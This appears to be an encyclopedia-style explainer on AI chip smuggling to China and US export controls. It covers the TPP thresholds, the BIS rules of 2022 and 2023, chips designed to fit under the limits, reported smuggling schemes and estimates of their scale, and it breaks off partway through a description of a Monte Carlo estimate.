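# AI chip smuggling as a national security issue and its effect on US policy

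## AI chips, export law and the meaning of smuggling

AI chip smuggling is the deliberate, illegal transfer of advanced processors to places or buyers that US law bars from receiving them without a license. Most known cases involve China. The chips come mainly from two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, and perform the parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. The United States began restricting their sale to China in October 2022, citing the hardware's military as well as civilian uses. Federal prosecutors have since charged several groups of people with evading the restrictions, and officials in Washington now treat the smuggling more as a security threat than as a customs offense.

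### One chip, many uses

An AI chip repeatedly multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, an operation called multiply-accumulate, in thousands of places on the silicon at once. A chatbot produces each word by passing long lists of numbers through layers of these multiplications. A targeting program that picks out vehicles in a drone image does the same with different numbers. A simulation of a warhead divides the object into small cells and computes the pressure and temperature in each, which also consists largely of multiplying and adding. The same chip can do all three jobs, and only the software differs.

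Nvidia advertises its H100, a data-center chip launched in 2022, for chatbots, training large models, DNA sequence alignment and scientific computing. Export lawyers call the chip dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. The specifications of some dual-use goods hint at their purpose, as radiation hardening does for an electronic part, but an H100 bound for a hospital has the same part number as one bound for an army laboratory.

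Inspecting chips after delivery reveals little about how they are used. An official on an end-use check, a visit to confirm that exported goods are at the expected location and with the expected user, can count servers but cannot see what they have computed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the indirect signs. Power consumption reveals a large cluster, but on its own it cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Classifiers that also track network traffic and the activity of the chips' cores have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative data centers, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that someone was training a model, not whether the model was for advertising or missile guidance.

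### Security and trade

In ordinary trade, a government's interest in a chip sale is mostly limited to taxes, product safety and honest invoices. The seller has little reason to ask what the buyer will compute, and every sale brings in revenue and ties another customer to American technology. Under the national security framing, access to AI chips is mainly a question of military and intelligence advantage, so a profitable sale can still be a loss because of what it allows the buyer's country to do. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the preamble to a November 2026 rule. It said advanced computing power could support more effective weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things.

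The framing also changes how serious smuggling looks. When cigarettes are smuggled, a government loses duty that it can recover through a fine. If the security reasoning is right, a smuggled cluster of AI chips adds to a rival's capacity for as long as it runs, even if the shipper is convicted two years later.

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute that governs US export controls, as part of that year's defense bill. Its opening section, the U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2019), permits controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and only to the extent necessary. Permitted purposes include furthering American foreign policy and restricting goods that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. Because the military test concerns a country's potential rather than a particular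 buyer's intentions, it leaves room for controls on sales to civilian firms.

Congress did not settle how to weigh security against export competitiveness. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a Congressional Research Service report by Fergusson and Kerr (2021), described this balance as a problem that had occupied Congress and the executive branch for decades. The problem remained in May 2025, when BIS announced that it was dropping a plan for worldwide chip licensing. BIS cited possible harm to American innovation and to relations with partner countries, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

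### Who makes the rules and who prosecutes

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations under the 2018 act and decides on license applications together with other agencies. The rules cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a single foreign country. They also cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because Taiwanese plants manufacture most of Nvidia's advanced chips. Two foreign companies can therefore break American law by trading a server in Kuala Lumpur.

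The bureau also has police powers. The enforcement section of the act lets the Commerce Department issue subpoenas, seize goods, run undercover operations, make arrests, and inspect buyers both before it grants a license and after the goods arrive. BIS imposes civil penalties, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases, which it does against people who break the rules willfully. Morrison Foerster notes that the civil and criminal investigations often run at the same time.

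Willfulness is the main legal difference between criminal and civil export violations. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section sets a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each willful violation. The section's civil provision does not mention willfulness, so a company that misreads the rules in good faith can still be fined. BIS's *Penalties* page puts the maximum civil fine at $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum normally rises with inflation each year, but the White House budget office cancelled the 2026 adjustment, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

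The maximum civil penalty for an AI chip violation is usually twice the value of the transaction, because that amount exceeds the fixed sum once the transaction is worth more than about $187,000. For a $10 million shipment, the civil maximum is $20 million, twenty times the maximum criminal fine for one violation. A criminal conviction also brings forfeiture of the proceeds and the goods.

A denial order from BIS may harm a trading company more than any fine. The order bars a person from every transaction under the export rules and forbids other businesses to take part in such transactions with that person. After certain convictions, it can last up to ten years. BIS can also issue a renewable temporary order of up to 180 days, without first hearing from the company, if it believes a violation is imminent or under way.

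### What the chip is and who is buying it

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. Controls based on the item and controls based on the end user or end use are in separate parts of the regulations, and the two kinds work quite differently.

For the item, BIS needed a number that could rank chips of different designs. It settled on total processing performance, or TPP. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula as:

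TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The doubled figure is the speed printed on a datasheet, and the formula multiplies it by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length puts both speeds on the same scale.

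The speed has to be the "dense" one. Datasheets often advertise a higher figure that applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip saves time by skipping zeros. Nvidia lists the main version of the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, and a footnote in a datasheet from Nvidia (2024) explains that the speed without sparsity is half the advertised one. The calculation for the H100 is then:

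989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The main threshold is 4,800, so the H100 exceeds it more than three times over. Using 8-bit numbers gives practically the same result (1,979 × 8). The 64-bit arithmetic that physicists prefer for simulations gives 67 × 64, or about 4,300, which on its own would leave the chip below the threshold. BIS counts the highest value a chip achieves, so the H100 is controlled because of its speed at AI arithmetic, even though a weapons laboratory might want it for 64-bit simulations.

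A buyer could easily have gotten around a single threshold by wiring together many small chips that each fell just below it. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimeters. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 600 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, which exceeds the limit of 5.92, so it falls under the same control as an H100. The same TPP on 800 square millimeters gives a density of 5, which puts the chip in a lower controlled tier. The entry does not cover chips with a TPP below 4,800 if they are not designed or marketed for data centers.

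Some export controls depend on who the buyer is. Exports to foreign organizations on BIS's Entity List need a license, and separate rules restrict sales to military end users, meaning armed forces and bodies that support them. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a license to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, or in another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. This requirement is based on the company's nationality and applies whether or not it has military links. Doubts arose about the requirement after the US changed course on worldwide licensing in 2025. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that BIS removed these doubts in guidance of May 31, 2026, which covers subsidiaries operating in third countries.

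An exporter can apply an item control using only a datasheet and a delivery address, but the control restricts sales to a Chinese hospital as well as a Chinese missile institute. A list of military buyers is much narrower, but it works only if the seller knows who is behind an order and the chips stay with the customer who bought them. Ansari points out that the chip controls depend on an ability to verify end use after a sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not themselves provide that ability.

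### Four routes to computing power

News that a Chinese company is using restricted Nvidia chips is not by itself evidence of smuggling, though it is often treated as such. Some of those chips reached China before the controls existed, and Chinese companies now have several ways to obtain computing power, most of them lawful at least some of the time.

Diversion is the movement of a chip to a place or buyer other than the one declared or permitted. It becomes smuggling when it is deliberate and unlawful. A typical scheme would involve an order in the name of a permitted buyer, false shipping papers and onward delivery to China. The U.S. Code also forbids anyone to buy, store, transport, finance or forward controlled goods while knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, so a freight company or warehouse owner can be guilty alongside the seller. It separately forbids false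 statements to the government about an export. A manufacturer deceived by a customer is not a smuggler merely because its chips were smuggled.

An exporter with a license may legally ship controlled chips to China. For years, this was rarely a practical option for the best chips because BIS presumed that it would deny applications. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, 2026, officials judge applications for some chips case by case. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and must ship from the United States to users in China or Macau. The H100 falls below both limits, so an H100 in Shenzhen may be contraband or a lawful purchase, depending on whether its export was licensed. Even a licensed sale is unlawful if the exporter lied in the application or breaks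 the license's conditions.

**Sale below the threshold.** A chip too weak to meet any of the performance tests needs no license under the AI chip entry, even if it is shipped to China. It is also legal to design a chip to stay below the thresholds, although critics may regard this as evading the spirit of the controls. Controls on buyers still apply, so selling such a chip to a company on the Entity List can be illegal.

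Remote access lets a customer use chips over a network from another country, so no chip crosses a border. Export law developed around shipments and fits this badly. If a Chinese company's subsidiary buys H100s for its own data center in Malaysia, the headquarters control applies and the seller needs a license. If the same company rents time on H100s that a Malaysian firm owns, the law was much less clear until late 2026. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license when they know that the chips will go into a data center that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or another embargoed country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. The requirement also covers a data center that crosses that threshold later,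 after buying its chips for other customers. In the new rule, BIS made assertions about whether similar arrangements were already unlawful before that date, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

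## How commercial AI chips came under security controls, 2018 to 2023

When Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, a Chinese company could usually buy Nvidia's fastest AI chips without a license if it was not on a restricted list and planned no military use. By the end of 2023, BIS required a license for almost any such sale to China, and its default was to deny one. Officials stopped relying on the buyer's identity mainly because they doubted that sellers or the US government could tell civilian customers from military ones.

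### Blocking named buyers

The US government was blocking particular computer buyers before the 2018 act. In February 2015, BIS added four Chinese organizations to the Entity List: the military's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the October 2022 chip rule, restates the grounds for the listing. The university had built the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 supercomputers with American processors and circuit boards, and US officials believed that the machines served "nuclear explosive activities."

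In June 2019, BIS listed five more organizations, including the commercial server maker Sugon. It cited their military ties and their work on exascale computers, which perform a billion billion operations per second. In April 2021, it listed another seven, including the chip designer Phytium, saying they supported China's armed forces or weapons programs.

Other rules covered military customers that were not on any list. Since 2007, exporters had needed a license to send certain goods to China if they knew the goods were for a military end use. In 2020, BIS extended the requirement to military end users.

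These controls depended on someone knowing the facts in time. The interagency committee that runs the Entity List can add an organization only with reasonable cause, based on "specific and articulable facts." Tianhe-2 became the world's fastest computer in 2013, so its American parts were already in place when BIS listed the university two years later. A listing also covers only the organization it names, so a blocked institute could order through a front company, a business that hides the real buyer. The seller would see an ordinary technology firm until investigators connected the two.

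Another reason BIS gave in the 2022 rule was that conventional controls did little to keep listed organizations from getting the many supercomputer parts that rely on American technology but are made in foreign factories. BIS also noted that the existing limits on Americans' support for weapons programs generally applied only when the person knew about the prohibited use.

According to BIS, China's policy of military-civil fusion made it much harder for sellers to know who would use their chips. Under the policy, civilian firms, universities and the armed forces share technology and resources. A university in Shanghai might truthfully say it wants a cluster for medical imaging, and the seller would still not know who will be using it in two years. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, a briefing for exporters, Kendler (2022), the BIS official in charge of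 licensing, said the policy sought to remove the barriers between China's military and its civilian research and commercial sectors.

China has published the policy, but its effects are less clear. When BIS explained the 2022 rule, it did not estimate how many chips, or how much computing time, had passed from civilian buyers to the military. Researchers later looked for evidence in Chinese military purchasing records.

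### The largest possible lead

In a speech to a technology conference on September 16, 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For these chips, he rejected the earlier policy, which he called a "sliding scale." Under that policy, the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain key technologies, so American companies could sell China better chips as China's own chips improved.

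He also said the restrictions imposed on Russia that year had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment. He concluded that thoroughly applied controls could harm an adversary and, over time, weaken its forces on the battlefield.

The new aim reached well beyond military buyers. Selling chips to a Chinese hospital does not help a missile institute unless the chips are diverted, but it does add to China's total computing capacity, so it slightly undermines the goal of the largest possible lead. Kendler told exporters that the October measures were meant to achieve the kind of lead Sullivan had described, while BIS wrote mainly about military and surveillance uses in the rule itself. American officials have since used both explanations, although they justify different restrictions.

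### The rule of October 7, 2022

BIS had already restricted particular chips. In late August 2022, Nvidia and AMD disclosed that the government had ordered them to obtain licenses before sending their best AI chips to China. Nvidia had expected $400 million in sales to China that quarter, according to Fortune (2023). Such an order, sent by letter, binds only the company that receives it. A questioner at Kendler's briefing pointed out that the manufacturers who built the same chips into computers had received no letters. Kendler declined to say whether any letters existed.

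The October rule applied to every exporter. To justify it, BIS wrote that China was already using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions, planning and logistics, and in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It also cited the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and the surveillance of citizens "without regard for basic human rights." BIS supported the claims about weapons design with its earlier Entity List decisions on supercomputers, but it gave no similarly specific example of an AI chip in a radar or jamming system.

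A chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions at once:

- It could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting traffic in both directions.
- Its speed multiplied by the bit length, an early version of TPP, came to 4,800 or more.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its link to other chips runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had set the limits just low enough to cover the A100, which had been on sale since 2020. The newer H100 exceeded both limits by a wide margin.

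BIS set a presumption of denial for most applications, even without evidence against the particular buyer, citing the risk that someone would use the chips against American security or foreign policy interests. It said it would review applications case by case for plants in China owned by American or allied companies, an exception that mattered mainly for chipmaking equipment. BIS expected the new requirements for chips and computers to produce about 1,600 more license applications a year.

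Alongside the new control, BIS continued to restrict particular users and uses. It extended the restrictions on 28 organizations already on the Entity List to cover more foreign-made goods. The 28 included the supercomputing centers and several surveillance companies, such as Megvii and Dahua. BIS also restricted supplies for any supercomputer in China that reached 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion operations per second, on 64-bit numbers within a space of about 1,200 cubic meters.

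Kendler called the measures narrow, and they did cover only a narrow range of chips. An ordinary laptop processor fell far below the thresholds. But the measures applied to buyers throughout China.

### Chips built to fit the rule

The new rules covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could comply by selling a chip that met just one. In November 2022 it confirmed that it was offering Chinese customers the A800. This was the first known attempt by an American chip company to build an advanced processor for China that complied with them, Reuters reported in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (2022). The A800 was an A100 with the same processing speed but a slower link to other chips, which ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Offers Slower Chip For China That Meets US Export Controls*.

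Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. The second claim was relevant because the rule also covered any chip that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

The company then did the same with the H100. Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* reports that a source in the Chinese chip industry told Reuters the H800's link ran at about half the H100's rate, and it gives the H800's rate as 300 gigabytes per second. Nvidia lists the H100 at 900, so half would be about 450, but both figures are well below the limit.

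Link speed matters because no single chip can train a large model. Thousands of chips each compute part of a result and exchange it with the others before starting the next step. A slow link keeps the chips waiting, for longer the more data they have to exchange. If a cluster of A100s spends 90% of its time computing and 10% exchanging data, using A800s instead makes the exchange take 50% longer but the whole job only 5% longer. Engineers can reduce the delay further by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less.

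Selling these chips was legal, so a Chinese company that bought ten thousand A800s in early 2023 had smuggled nothing.

### The October 2023 revision

Within a year, BIS concluded that link speed was the wrong measure. It wrote in its revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that it had learned that chips outside the original control could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. The rule, which was released in October 2023 and took effect on November 17, therefore removed link speed from the test and kept the TPP threshold of 4,800.

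| Chip | TPP | Link, gigabytes per second | License for China from October 2022? | From November 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | No | Yes |

BIS also added a limit on performance density to stop manufacturers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now fell under the strictest control if its performance density was high enough.

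BIS treated a tier of less powerful chips more leniently. Exporters could send them to China without a license if they notified BIS and the government did not object within 25 days. The exception did not cover military end users or end uses.

The revision also reached beyond China. BIS had already extended the original controls to Macau in January 2023 because of the risk that goods would move from there to the mainland. The October revision required licenses to export the most powerful data-center chips to countries on any of three government lists, covering national security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, with exceptions for close partners. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam were among the countries newly affected.

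For most of these countries, BIS presumed that it would approve a sale, but the license requirement let officials examine the buyer before the chips left. If the buyer or its parent company was based in China, BIS presumed that it would deny the license.

Diversion was a large part of the reason, as BIS wanted to "further impair diversion channels through third countries," particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI. It cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad, but it named no companies and gave no quantities. Much of this was probably lawful at the time, since the 2022 rule restricted chips going to China and barely covered Chinese companies' purchases elsewhere. The new country requirement did not cover Malaysia or Singapore, so a local company there could still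 buy H100s without a license.

### The argument in steps

BIS never set out its reasoning as a formal argument. Reconstructed from the two rules and Kendler's briefing, it runs roughly as follows.

1. China's armed forces use advanced computing to design weapons, and they are adopting AI for planning, intelligence and electronic warfare. *Factual claim.*
2. The chips that do this work are the same ones that civilian customers buy. *Factual claim.*
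3. Because of military-civil fusion and indirect purchases, neither sellers nor American officials can reliably tell which sales will lead to military use. *Factual claim about what outsiders can know.*
4. Controls on known military buyers therefore miss enough computing power to matter. *Factual claim about a quantity that BIS did not estimate.*
5. Restricting the whole country will slow China's military by more than Chinese and other foreign suppliers can make up. *Factual prediction.*
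6. Preventing that military use is worth the loss of civilian trade, research ties and goodwill. *Judgment about acceptable risk.*

The conclusion is that every buyer in China should need a license and most should expect a refusal.

The claim that the same chips serve both kinds of customer is the best supported of these. The evidence on Chinese weapons design was also fairly specific, at least for supercomputers. BIS offered much less evidence of how much computing power the old controls had missed, even though the case for extending the controls from named buyers to a whole country depends on it.

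Even with better evidence, people could disagree about whether the risk justifies the policy. If two in every hundred AI chips sold to Chinese civilians ended up being used for military work, a government that stopped those two by banning all the sales would also block 98 harmless ones. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the two chips would be used for and how much danger the government is prepared to accept.

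BIS was most open about this judgment in a related part of the rules, which covers Americans who help Chinese factories make advanced chips. In its 2023 replies to public comments, BIS acknowledged that some of this help might have nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, but said a "significant possibility" of a link was enough to require a license. Anyone who thought a particular job was harmless could say so in the application, which meant that the exporter, rather than the government, now had to show what the chips were for.

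For anyone who accepts Sullivan's goal of keeping the largest possible US lead, the case for the controls depends little on claims about hidden military buyers, because purely civilian computing power also narrows that lead.

### Objections at the time

China rejected the security explanation. On October 8, 2022, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused the United States of abusing export controls to hold back Chinese companies and preserve its own technological dominance. Sullivan's speech had made this accusation easier to argue because he had named a larger technological lead as the goal. In December, China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization. The US government replied that the organization was not the place to resolve national security questions. BIS maintained that the controls "were not implemented as protective trade measures."

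BIS also received 43 public comments on the October 2022 rule and summarized them in 2023 without naming the commenters. One commenter cited research showing that Chinese military systems rely mainly on older chips made in China, which American controls would barely affect. BIS conceded that this might be true of some weapons, but said that advanced chips were critical for hypersonic missiles and for the supercomputers that help design weapons. That concession leaves the military case for the controls depending largely on the computers that design weapons and train models, and much less on the chips inside the weapons. The same commenter thought China could probably make more advanced chips itself, slowly and at significant cost. Supporters of the controls could reasonably count that delay as a success.

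Others expected the policy to backfire commercially. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American companies, and another commenter said the rule had already significantly helped China's materials suppliers. A third pointed out that companies often reinvest their Chinese revenue in research, which helps them stay ahead. BIS accepted that Chinese suppliers might gain and said it would monitor them. It replied to broader concerns about harm to trade by saying they "cannot deter" it from protecting national security, which assumes that BIS is right about the risk.

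One commenter on the rule argued that the United States would struggle to achieve Sullivan's goal of keeping the largest possible lead if it acted alone and alienated its allies. BIS had imposed the chip controls unilaterally. It said it would submit them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinates export controls, but it did not wait for agreement because it believed a delay would give Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

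Some commenters suggested that sellers could manage the risk themselves, since large companies already ran sophisticated programs to screen out military customers. BIS replied that such programs are designed to follow the rules as written. The A800 supports this point, because Nvidia had complied with the 2022 rule and still supplied chips that BIS considered nearly as useful for training as those it had banned.

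Some also complained that the controls were too weak. One commenter observed that Chinese users could get around the supercomputer restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. BIS said it shared the concern and asked the public for suggestions, but the 2023 revision contained no general limit on remote access.

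## How smuggling became a security priority, 2023 to mid-2025

The US government began organizing to fight technology smuggling before anyone had shown that large numbers of AI chips were reaching China illegally. In February 2023, four months after the first chip rule, the Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force to pursue people who supplied advanced technology to rival states. Most of the evidence of chip smuggling came later, from journalists and a few think-tank researchers. That evidence was still limited in January 2025, when the Biden administration cited the risk of diversion to help justify limits on chip sales to most of the world.

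### The strike force

*Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force* (2023) named China, Iran, Russia and North Korea as the adversaries of concern. Its reasons closely followed those in the October 2022 rule and included the danger that a rival could break the codes protecting classified information. It listed AI alongside other technologies, such as quantum computing and biosciences, and cited no case of AI chip smuggling.

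The strike force combined BIS agents with the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and 14 US Attorneys' Offices in 12 metropolitan areas. Its leaders were the head of export enforcement at BIS and the head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, which also handles espionage and terrorism. Officials promised closer ties to the intelligence agencies too, so a trader who lied about a chip shipment could now draw the attention of officials who normally worked on espionage cases.

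### From handfuls of chips to $120 million orders

The trade that reporters first found was small, and it was legal in China. In June 2023, two vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market offered Reuters A100s at $20,000 each, about double the usual price, according to *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips* (Inquirer Business, 2023). Ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China said they could easily get small numbers of the chips. They bought stock left over from big American orders, or imported through companies registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Most buyers were startups, app developers, researchers or gamers, though one vendor also mentioned local authorities.

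Reuters could not estimate the total. A research firm it cited estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s, far more than these vendors could supply. One Shanghai analyst thought Washington was probably not too concerned about small deals and would enforce the rules more strictly only if China began to catch up.

Some people in Washington were already worried. The next day, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, published a commentary, *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls* (2023), which pointed to reports that China's top nuclear weapons laboratory had obtained restricted chips. It also cited a report that 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips were already in China. That count is poor evidence of smuggling because it may include A100s sold before autumn 2022, when Nvidia could still sell them to most Chinese customers.

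In October 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald estimated the scale of smuggling in CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, drawing on an earlier study by Grunewald and Aird (2023), *AI chip smuggling into China*. Their best guess was that hundreds of controlled chips, or plausibly the low thousands, would enter China that year, mostly through independent entrepreneurs. They expected that a determined effort would bring in thousands to tens of thousands a year. Ideally, they wrote, the total would stay in the tens or hundreds, well below what a single AI laboratory needs.

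They also proposed a way for BIS to find out whether it was failing. BIS would keep a register of exported chips and inspect a random sample. If smugglers have taken N chips from a worldwide stock of S, each inspection has a chance of 1 − N/S of missing the problem, and repeated inspections multiply those chances together. The number needed to detect the smuggling with confidence p is therefore:

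inspections = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of a million exported chips had been smuggled, inspecting 229 chips chosen at random would give a 90% chance of detecting at least one smuggled chip. Doing this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, or roughly one for every 2,000 chips. The inspections would show whether a large number of chips had gone missing, though they would not find most of them. Inspectors would also need a register of where exported chips were supposed to be, and BIS had no reliable one.

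Journalists described far larger deals the following year. In July 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia chips, some offering eight-chip servers for about $300,000, according to Semafor's *China's underground AI chip market* (2024). In August, the New York Times investigation *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, by Swanson and Fu, described a Shenzhen trader who said he had shipped servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland. He showed Swanson and Fu photographs and a message arranging the delivery for $103 million. They called the overall scale of the trade unclear.

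The same month, The Information reported an order for about 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) retells how it worked. A company in eastern China approached a broker in Malaysia, who helped it set up a shell company there with its own website and email address. The broker rented space in a Malaysian data center and put the chips there on arrival, in case Nvidia staff came to inspect. Some weeks later, the chips went to China.

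These accounts rely largely on interviews with traders, who may exaggerate to attract customers. But several newsrooms independently heard about similar methods, and some saw documents. By the end of 2024, there was good evidence that smuggling went beyond a few cards sold at market stalls.

### Limits on most of the world

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Dept Global Restrictions on AI Technologies* (2025) explains that the earlier rules had left many destinations uncontrolled, so chips sold there could move on to China. The new rule exempted 18 close allies and kept the existing restrictions on China and other embargoed countries. Everyone else faced limits, which the administration summarized in The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic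 Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- An order of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license and did not count toward a country's cap.
- Larger orders from ordinary buyers came out of a national allowance of about 50,000 chips, which a government could double by aligning its export controls and other policies with those of the United States.
- A company that met US security standards could apply to buy up to 320,000 chips over two years.

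The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) sets the small-order limit at 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each.

A national cap limits how many chips can be diverted even when the screening of buyers fails. An official who examines a Malaysian company may be fooled by a good website and a rented server room, but the cap still limits the number of chips at risk. National security adviser Jake Sullivan told reporters that rival countries would find it harder to get around the controls by smuggling chips or renting them remotely, according to NTD's *Federal Government Announces New Export Restrictions on AI Tech*.

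The exemption for small orders weakened this protection. If the Malaysian broker had split the order for 2,400 H100s between two shell companies, and nobody had recognized them as shells, both halves would have fallen below the limit.

Preventing diversion was only part of the rule's purpose. Sullivan wanted the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI to stay in the United States or with its closest allies. That aim restricts data-center companies in India whether or not they are honest. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that adversaries could use AI to run nuclear simulations and develop biological weapons, according to Defense One's *New AI-export rule aims to ease sales to allies, limit leaks* (2025). A White House official told reporters that American models were six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that every minute counted. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach"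 and accused the administration of trying to rig the market.

The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the rule would have imposed burdensome paperwork and damaged relations with dozens of countries by demoting them to "second-tier status." BIS head Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore the rule until the bureau could formally repeal it, and BIS promised a replacement.

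Kessler still wanted to keep the technology from adversaries. On the same day, BIS issued guidance for sellers on guarding against diversion. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, the suggested checks include getting a written statement from the data center that the customer is authorized to operate there and that the building can run the servers. The guidance also suggests an additional review for data centers above 10 megawatts, enough to power several thousand H100s.

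The guidance left most of the checking to the seller and set no limit on how many chips a country could buy. It might have caught a careless smuggler with no data center, but the broker in the Malaysian case had rented space in a real one and could perhaps have produced such a statement.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and their performance startled American investors and officials. DeepSeek had developed both using H800s, the modified H100s that Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed.

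Grunewald and Fist rejected that conclusion. DeepSeek had bought its H800s before the controls covered them, and they estimated that such chips performed only 10 to 30% worse than the versions sold elsewhere, so in their view effective restrictions had barely begun. They added that DeepSeek's models would have been even better with better chips, which is plausible but untested. When asked about money in 2024, the company's founder had replied that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

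DeepSeek's success convinced people who already suspected large-scale smuggling that the company had more chips than it admitted. In April 2025, the House of Representatives' select committee on China wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that were by then restricted. These could include H800s bought lawfully in early 2023, so the claim alone does not imply smuggling. Nvidia had said in January that DeepSeek's work relied on computing power that complied with the controls. DeepSeek did show that lawful sales of slightly weaker chips had mattered a great deal, which made it harder to blame smugglers alone for China's progress.

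### Estimating the smuggling of 2024

In June 2025, Grunewald and Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They described the figure as an extrapolation from known reports, not a total of confirmed cases.

Chinese AI developers had a clear motive to use smuggled chips. They estimated that the best banned chip was about seven times as good for AI training as the best chip that could legally be exported to China, and two to three times as good as the best Chinese chip. They noted that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two had been trained on Chinese chips. This shows a strong preference for American hardware, though developers could have met much of their demand legally with A800s, H800s and older stock.

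Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for individual cards. Where sellers gave figures, stock averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing. At those averages, the listings would total about 100,000 chips. They considered this total unreliable because only some sellers stated their stock and some listings were probably fake. Two sellers may also have been advertising the same servers.

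The main estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each unknown quantity from a plausible range, calculates the number of smuggled chips, and repeats this many times to see how the answers spread out. The appendix describes two smuggling routes. In the first, many small vendors use shell companies to import chips:

chips per year = vendors × chips sold per vendor per month × 12

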